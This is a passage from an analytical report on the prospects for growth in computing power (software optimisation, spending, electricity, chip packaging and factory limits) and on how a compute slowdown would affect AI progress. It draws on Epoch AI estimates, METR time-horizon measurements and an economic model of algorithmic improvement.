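Python is slow because it interprets each statement while the program runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine instructions beforehand. The next large gain came from changing the order in which the program reads memory. The computer stores a matrix row by row, but the original program read one matrix column by column, jumping 4,096 places each time. The new order lets it read neighbouring numbers, which the processor fetches together. Computing the result in blocks also reduces memory accesses. One row of the result takes about 16.8 million accesses, while a 64-by-64 block, which contains just as many numbers, takes about 528,000.

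A 53,292-fold gain equals nearly 16 doublings, or about 31 years of growth at one doubling every two years. But it can happen only once, because the final version already runs at 42% of the processor's peak speed and could become at most 2.4 times faster with the same arithmetic on the same machine. Some of the gain also came from using hardware that the Python version had left idle, including 17 of the 18 cores. Software improvements like this make use of computing power that Moore's law had already supplied.

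AI developers have already taken most of this gain. They often write in Python, but the heavy calculations run in carefully optimised libraries. Emery Berger, writing on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer designers, notes that libraries written in C go a long way towards solving Python's speed problem. Ordinary software wastes more. Berger reports that Python uses 24 bytes for a whole number that needs 4, and that the best Python compiler often achieves only a twofold speed-up. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* points out that programmers often adapt an existing program to a new task. If each adaptation is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, twenty on top of each other run at about 1% of the possible speed (0.8²⁰).

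Better algorithms, which solve a problem in fewer steps, can matter just as much. Since the late 1970s, they have sped up calculations of how much a network of pipes or roads can carry, known as the maximum-flow problem, nearly as much as better hardware has. Specialised chips can run suitable programs tens to hundreds of times faster, according to Schardl. Nvidia's tensor cores are an example, and brain-inspired chips may become another. Perkowitz cites a 2025 report that one of Intel's brain-inspired chips handled three times as much matrix multiplication as a standard GPU with half the energy.

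Leiserson and colleagues call such gains "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Smaller transistors helped every program on the chip, but a faster method for maximum flow helps only the programs that use it. Each gain also depends on someone finding a particular inefficiency, and people tend to find the easiest ones first. MIT CSAIL warns that improvements may be dramatic at first and then take a lot of effort for little return. This work doesn't depend on new results in optics or materials science, but it can't provide the steady doubling that Moore's law did.

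### What each technology is waiting for

The argument that computing power will stall for want of supporting sciences applies most directly to technologies that still need a scientific result. Others mainly need a reliable manufacturing process or a lower price.

| Waiting mainly on | Technology | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Science | General-purpose optical processors | Practical ways to store light and to switch one beam with another |
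| Science | Large quantum computers | Qubits with few enough errors, and useful algorithms for more problems |
| Manufacturing | Nanostack and stacked silicon sheets | Billions of working transistors per chip, and cooling for many layers |
| Manufacturing | Nanotube and atom-thin channels | Uniform material and good electrical contacts |
| Cost | Optical data links and taller memory stacks | Lower prices |
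| Cost | Brain-inspired and other specialised chips | A market large enough to pay for new designs and software |
| Cost | Faster software | Programmers' time |

The boundaries are not sharp. Contacts for atom-thin materials, for example, are partly a problem in solid-state physics. Perkowitz also expects the industry's large investment in CMOS, and in the computers built around it, to hold back approaches that work well in the laboratory.

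Technologies in the manufacturing and cost groups could keep computing power growing for years without a scientific breakthrough. But two decades of Moore's law would take ten doublings, and nanostack offers less than one doubling in density. The other improvements would have to supply the remaining nine or so, and many of them apply only to certain programs or can be used only once. Delays in optics or quantum physics would therefore be unlikely to stall growth in the next few years, but growth at the old rate into the 2040s probably depends on a kind of switch that nobody can yet manufacture.

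## Can more spending keep computing power growing if chips improve slowly?

More spending can keep installed compute growing quickly for several years even if chips barely improve, but not for decades. At the current rate of growth, buyers would have to spend about 40% of today's world economic output on chips alone within ten years. Growth may slow well before then, because electricity supply, memory production and factory capacity take years to expand however much companies spend.

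### Ten years of growth, with and without more money

The table continues the recent growth of spending (about 1.68-fold a year) and of price-performance (1.49-fold by Epoch AI's estimate) for ten years.

| Spending on chips | Price-performance | Yearly growth in compute sold | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| Keeps growing | Stops growing | 1.68-fold | 180-fold |
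| Stops growing | Keeps growing | 1.49-fold | 54-fold |
| Stops growing | Stops growing | none | none |

Over ten years, rising spending alone would therefore add more compute than better chips alone. But buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of $240 billion a year. A 180-fold increase would bring that to more than $40 trillion a year, while world output is a little over $100 trillion.

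Growth in installed compute slows more gradually than growth in sales. After a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year's chips make up 60% of installed compute. If spending then stayed flat while price-performance kept rising, installed compute would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If price-performance stopped rising too, it would grow 1.6-fold, 1.4-fold and 1.3-fold, since buyers would add the same amount every year. These figures ignore old chips that owners switch off. Even a complete stall in chip technology would take years to bring growth in installed compute close to zero.

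### Capital and debt

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves about as much for the fourth quarter as they spent in the third.

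According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to double to $957 billion in 2026 and to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* puts the 2027 growth at 60%, up from an earlier forecast of 50%. Some of the money will go to higher equipment prices rather than more equipment. Even so, if spending on AI chips also rose 60% and price-performance kept improving at its current pace, the compute sold would grow 2.4-fold in 2027, almost as fast as now. Keeping that up would soon become very expensive. If spending grew 1.68-fold a year after 2027, the nine companies would be spending about $7 trillion a year by 2030.

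Profits can't pay for this growth in spending much longer. By May 2026, capital spending already took up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies are therefore borrowing more. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes research by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings on what this borrowing means for the credit of six of the largest investors. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the growth of AI debt was making the financial system riskier.

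Some companies are better placed than others to keep spending. Microsoft's cash flow was well above expectations in October, while high costs were pushing some of its rivals to raise more money from investors and lenders, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

A financial crisis could cut spending much faster than a scientific obstacle could slow chip improvement. Suppose spending halved in one year while price-performance rose 1.49-fold. The compute sold that year would fall by a quarter, but installed compute would still grow by about 45%. Only several bad years in a row would nearly stall that growth.

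### What Epoch AI expected to be possible by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computation used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
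|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity at many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was probably feasible, with electricity the most likely limit and chips the next. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth of 3.3-fold a year from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in five years, and that is slower growth than the analysis assumed.

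### Electricity

Epoch AI estimated the 2030 run's power needs by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips using 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts, which is more than a single site was likely to have.

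Several sites can share a training run. Each one processes its own part of a batch of data, and they exchange results only when the batch is finished. Signals take about 0.11 seconds per exchange on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, which leaves time for 240 million exchanges in 300 days. Epoch AI therefore expected distance to be much less of a problem than finding enough electricity.

So far, the power available for AI has grown faster than the analysis assumed. The analysis projected that American AI data centres would grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to 30 in 2030, or 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's rented capacity has tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Single sites are growing too. According to Epoch AI (2026), Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7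 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest site.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money in supplying the electricity. Epoch AI estimated that power plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of H100 chips, and about 40% to the cost of the chips of 2030. Developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but a new American plant recently had to wait about five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it, though such delays can have causes other than electricity.

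### Packaging, memory and factories

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins stacks of that memory to the processor. Both were in short supply in 2024. TSMC was on course to increase its packaging capacity that year from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 34,000, and planned to add 60% a year until 2026. Memory makers had sold almost everything they could produce until 2026. Based on these figures, Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

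The analysis estimated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027. Packaging and memory have therefore held growth back less than Epoch AI feared, though they may still limit it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, notes that demand still exceeds supply.

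Factory capacity may become the next limit. In 2024 AI chips needed only about 5% of the wafers that TSMC could make with its 5 nm process, so production could grow by taking wafers from phones and personal computers. But if AI chips need 1.65 times as many wafers each year, they would use up a fixed supply in six years. The supply does grow, but TSMC's total wafer capacity rose by only 8% a year between 2014 and 2023. Epoch AI estimated that it could rise by 27% a year if TSMC increased its investment by 50% a year.

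Wafers are also getting more expensive. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, but Epoch AI calculated that this would mean only about 35% more chips each year. The rest would go into higher prices, which implies a rise of about 11% a year. Hutcheson found that the cost of silicon area has been rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it, so fitting more transistors on a wafer may no longer make up for its higher price. If so, each increase in spending buys less additional compute, and a slowdown in chip technology reduces the gain further.

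### Data and delays inside the computer

Training data limit the size of useful training runs but not the amount of computing power in the world. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and by 2025 some developers used 36 to 40 trillion. The searchable web holds about 500 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate of the limit that data place on training runs has a very wide range because it is unclear how much pictures and video can replace text. The estimate also leaves out data that AI systems generate.

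The last constraint is the time chips take to exchange results. A model processes data in layers, one after another, and each layer has to wait for this exchange, which takes a few ten-thousandths of a second however many chips there are. Developers can process more data at once, but beyond some point this adds little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates that these delays start to matter only for training runs at least 15 times as large as the one it projected for 2030.

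Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the years to 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts. They find current trends consistent with continued improvement in AI, but consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will make progress slow or plateau. Governments or companies may also choose to limit the growth of computing power.

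### Larger projects take longer

Big projects take time even when they are affordable. Epoch AI argues that this will slow the growth of each developer's compute, because investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They pay for a smaller step and wait to see whether it earns money before deciding on the next. They have to wait longer when the step is larger.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical lead time |
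|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

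A simple calculation gives the same delay. A project grows from $15 billion to about $770 billion in five steps, each multiplying its size by 2.2 and adding about a third of a year to the lead time. The first step therefore takes a third of a year longer than before, the second two thirds, and so on up to 1.7 years for the fifth. These delays total about five years.

The slowdown hasn't arrived yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some projects have also taken much less time than usual. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and the newer estimate for Hyperion is around two years earlier than Epoch AI's lead-time analysis expected (late 2029 or 2030). Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase may add only four months to lead times. But no company has yet had to wait for new factories to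 be built to meet its demand, and factories have the longest lead times.

### The limit on the length of training runs

Developers have also increased training compute by training models for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest training runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

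The reason is that a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to begin a time L earlier, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). What it achieves is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of about fourfold. So g is about 1.4 per year, and the best run length is 8.6 months. A longer run would achieve less than one that started later with better hardware and algorithms.

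Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4), unless developers add chips faster. Slow progress in chips would offset this a little, because developers would have less reason to wait for better ones. If chips stopped improving altogether, the best length for a run would rise to 11 months, allowing a one-time increase of about a quarter in the size of a run.

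### What became of a 2022 forecast

Cost has already slowed the growth of training compute once. Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used for the largest AI models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. In *AI and Compute* (January 2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated the cost of continuing at that rate, using the prices Google charged to rent out its AI chips.

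A model on the trend would have cost about $450 million to train at the end of 2021 and more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States by June 2026. Cheaper chips would have delayed this only slightly. If the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost would still have passed GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

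They were right about this. Computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4 used about 1/900 of what the old trend implied for mid-2025.

Lohn and Musser's wider expectations have held up less well. They thought that AI developers would have to rely less on computing power, and that nobody was likely to spend as much on one model in the near term as the search for the Higgs boson cost, about $13 billion. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, even suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. Yet Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3 had five years earlier. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, though it serves more than one model. Total AI investment will approach $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP, compared with the 2.2% that Lohn and Musser gave for the Apollo programme.

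Their method could show that the old growth rate would end, but not how fast growth would be afterwards. Calculations that project today's growth in spending forward until the amounts become absurd have the same limit.

### The case for a sharp slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, makes the most specific case of this kind. It compares three systems for training leading models:

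| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4 to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 to $28 billion |

The computing power of the largest systems grew about 3.55-fold a year and their cost about 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls the first figure just about plausible and the second implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops growing after 2028, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At the more recent estimate of 1.49-fold a year, that increase would take 19 years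 instead of 22 or 23.

Two readers of the essay accepted that growth would slow but questioned by how much. One expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028 even if investors were still willing to pay. The same reader thought computing power might get cheaper unusually fast until 2030, partly because Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear.

The other reader divided growth into computing power per unit of silicon, the amount of silicon produced, and the share of it in the largest system. For the next three years these would grow about 1.35-, 1.65- and 1.5-fold a year, or 3.4-fold together. Later the share could no longer rise, and this reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold and chip performance 1.2-fold, or about 1.56-fold a year together. The reader suggested that the essay predicted a sharper slowdown partly because it assumed fixed profit margins. The author replied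 that lower margins could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. The two estimates, 1.4-fold and 1.56-fold a year, are close, and both are much slower than today's growth.

Leading developers can delay the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI expects no "wall" at that point, because chips would still improve and even flat spending would add to the supply of chips.

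### Can revenue keep pace?

The main reply is that AI companies may earn enough to keep paying. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or almost $40 billion a year, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year. Spread over five years, the $140 billion system of 2028 would cost $28 billion a year, less than Anthropic already spends on all its compute. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, about four times Anthropic's current spending.

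Demand for AI also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large model with freely available weights. The estimate was based on how fast chips calculate and read their memory, and was adjusted to fit 111 real tests. Nvidia's Blackwell systems, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could produce between 500 million tokens a second for very long requests and 20 billion for short ones. Possible demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

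The growth rates matter more than these wide ranges. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. Even if demand were only a tenth of supply, it would catch up in just over two years. Signs of a shortage had already appeared in spring 2026. GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic was restricting use at busy hours.

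Supply has since turned out to grow faster than that for some uses. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need a lot of memory, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold growth is less than half the growth in demand. But the demand figures combine small and large models, and more tokens don't always bring in more money. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. If prices fall as fast as costs, a customer who uses ten times as many tokens may pay hardly more than before.

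Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers do pay more, because they move to better models and use them for more valuable work. If this continues, the $770 billion system of 2030 is much more plausible than it looked in 2025. Another five years of the same growth would bring the cost of the largest system to about $55 trillion, around half of the world's present output. Revenue could therefore delay the slowdown by some years, but could prevent it only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster than it ever has.

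## What would slower growth in computing power do to AI progress?

Slower growth in computing power would delay progress in AI but probably not end it. How long the delay lasts depends mostly on whether developers can keep improving their algorithms without using more and more compute for experiments. According to one economic model, which assumes they can't, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the pace of progress. But since that model appeared in 2025, AI has advanced faster than growth in compute seems able to explain.

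### Training runs and experiments

Larger training runs make better AI models, but with diminishing returns. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) starts from the usual scaling law, under which a language model's prediction error falls towards a floor as training computation C grows. The error above the floor is proportional to C^(−κ). With Lu's illustrative value of κ = 0.063, doubling the computation removes only about 4% of that error, and halving that error takes nearly 16 doublings. Steady improvement through training alone therefore needs exponential growth in computation.

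Developers also use compute for experiments to find better algorithms, which have the same effect as extra chips because they get the same result from less computation. Experiments may use most of the compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If compute grows more slowly, training runs grow more slowly, and algorithms may improve more slowly too.

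### METR's time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long skilled professionals take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time professionals need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, since AI systems are more reliable on short tasks.

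OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and AI systems usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. METR also cautions that its tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, with clear goals that a program can check.

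From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year.

### Why halving compute growth would halve progress

The model of Whitfill and colleagues has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C the computation used for training and E the computation used for experiments. A measures the quality of algorithms, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling C, and k is a constant. The second equation is the ideas equation that economists have applied to chip research, with experimental compute in place of researchers. The result follows in five steps:

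1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k × A^(−β) × E^λ. As with chip research, in the long run algorithms therefore improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.
2. The product A × C grows at the sum of the growth rates of A and C.
3. Suppose that raising A × C by 1% always raises the time horizon by γ%. The horizon then grows at γ times that sum.
4. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate g. The horizon therefore grows at the rate γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
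5. Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

These are continuous growth rates, so a change from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as a halving.

The assumption that γ is constant comes from the steady rates at which compute and the time horizon have both grown, which would be a coincidence if the effect of compute on the horizon had been changing. But the steadiness depends partly on the scale used to measure the horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in the horizon may have taken less compute than the same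 proportional growth would take now.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from the models' scores on other tests.

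This gave 30 data points. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope for both families and all the tests explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, which was too little to make the best use of the largest one. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute meant a horizon roughly 2.8 times as long.

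The fit holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive, because it comes from only two families. It also tests only the equation that links compute and algorithms to the horizon. The prediction about a slowdown depends just as much on the assumption that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve, which the fit can't confirm.

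Some of the flattening remained after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972. The projected delay to one-week tasks from a slowdown rose from two years in the main version to seven in this one.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from September 2025 press reports of OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate in the last year of the plans. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

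If computing power grew more slowly, AI systems would take until 2033, instead of 2029, to reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans a month. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Slower growth in computing power delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would come a year late, and one due at the start of 2033 would come five years late. OpenAI's plans implied that growth would fall by more than half, enough to delay a milestone due in 2029 by four years.

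The projections mainly assume that OpenAI follows its 2025 plans and that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, so that more or better researchers would make no difference. The second assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable, rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development by doing the research. They also tried a version in which researchers matter, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers about two thirds of the weight. In that version, with OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute and so contribute little of the growth.

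### How the projections compare with 2026

Neither assumption has held up well so far. OpenAI's spending has grown faster than planned. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July was presenting a figure of $856 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The slowdown may therefore begin later than 2028, though it could also come suddenly if OpenAI can't raise the money. In 2025 the company spent $34 billion in total and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

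The time horizon has grown much faster than the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027. Even if growth immediately fell to a quarter of its current rate, that horizon would arrive in 2029, well before the projected 2033.

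More compute probably explains only part of this acceleration. OpenAI's spending on compute was set to triple in 2026, and a dollar buys 1.4 to 1.5 times as much computation each year, so its compute would grow about 4.2- to 4.5-fold that year. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had historically grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, the horizon would double every five and a half to six months. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI's spending includes the cost of serving customers, but it is much slower growth than a doubling every 3.6 months.

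The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than their length. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress on METR's tasks may also overstate progress in general. METR's update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems, and its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with data from real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability,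 the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, AI will reach a one-month horizon on METR's scale long before it can reliably do a month of ordinary research, so a slowdown in compute would have more time to affect the later milestone.

### Better algorithms on the same hardware

Slower growth in computing power might not delay AI progress for long, because algorithms improve quickly and may not need growing compute to do so. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their own model that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of threefold, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

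Other measures give very different rates. Lu cites a finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months until 2019, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold in the two years to late 2024, or about 17-fold a year, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware and covers using models rather than training them.

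These estimates all come from years when compute was growing fast, so they can't show how quickly algorithms would improve without that growth. The recent acceleration gives a better clue. In November 2026 METR reported on AI research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says METR estimated that progress on the company's benchmark had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

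Progress roughly doubled in speed when the supply of research labour accelerated but growth in compute did not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, because extra labour should have made little difference if compute alone set the pace. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and attributes some of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. If that was a one-time gain, progress could slow to match growth in compute again once developers have exhausted it.

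### What a stall would do to forecasts

The formula in step 5 implies that the time horizon would stop growing if compute did, but it describes only the long run. With constant experimental compute, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly, as chips would with constant research effort. The table shows five years of growth, calculated from the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues and starting from the pace of 2019 to 2025.

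| Compute | Algorithms | Growth of the time horizon in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its past growth rate | Keep improving as before | about 380-fold |
| Grows 1.49-fold a year, because spending is flat but chips improve | Slow down in proportion | about 7-fold |
| Stalls | Keep improving 3.5-fold a year | about 18-fold |
| Stalls | Slow down as ideas get harder to find | 2.5-fold (β = 1) to 3.7-fold (β = 0.5) |

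The horizon grows more if compute stalls completely but algorithms keep improving rapidly than if compute only slows but improving algorithms depends on it. The link between compute and algorithms therefore matters as much for forecasting AI as the future of chips does.

In every row, AI systems eventually reach any given horizon, but a stall makes them take longer. Going from one-week to one-month tasks would take a little over one year on the old trend. During a stall, it would take about two and a half years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and between 6 and 18 years if they slowed down. A stall would therefore move forecasts of advanced AI later by about one year to well over a decade for this step alone.

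The absence of a ceiling is partly an assumption, because in the equations ideas never run out. Davidson mentions that this assumption could fail if some algorithms work, or occur to researchers, only at training scales nobody has tried yet. If much algorithmic progress depends on reaching new scales, a stall in compute could block particular abilities until growth resumed.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. If compute keeps growing quickly until 2028, a later slowdown does not delay any milestone that AI would reach by then. The probability that would have fallen in the years just after 2028 spreads over a much longer period, so a slowdown can add decades to the late end of a forecast while hardly changing the early end.

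## Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

AI already speeds up some of the work behind better hardware, mainly design and calculation. It has much less effect on how long experiments, manufacturing and construction take. In step 4 of the supporting-science argument, growth may stall until someone overcomes the obstacle. AI could shorten such a stall, but by how much depends on whether what's missing is an idea or a reliable physical process.

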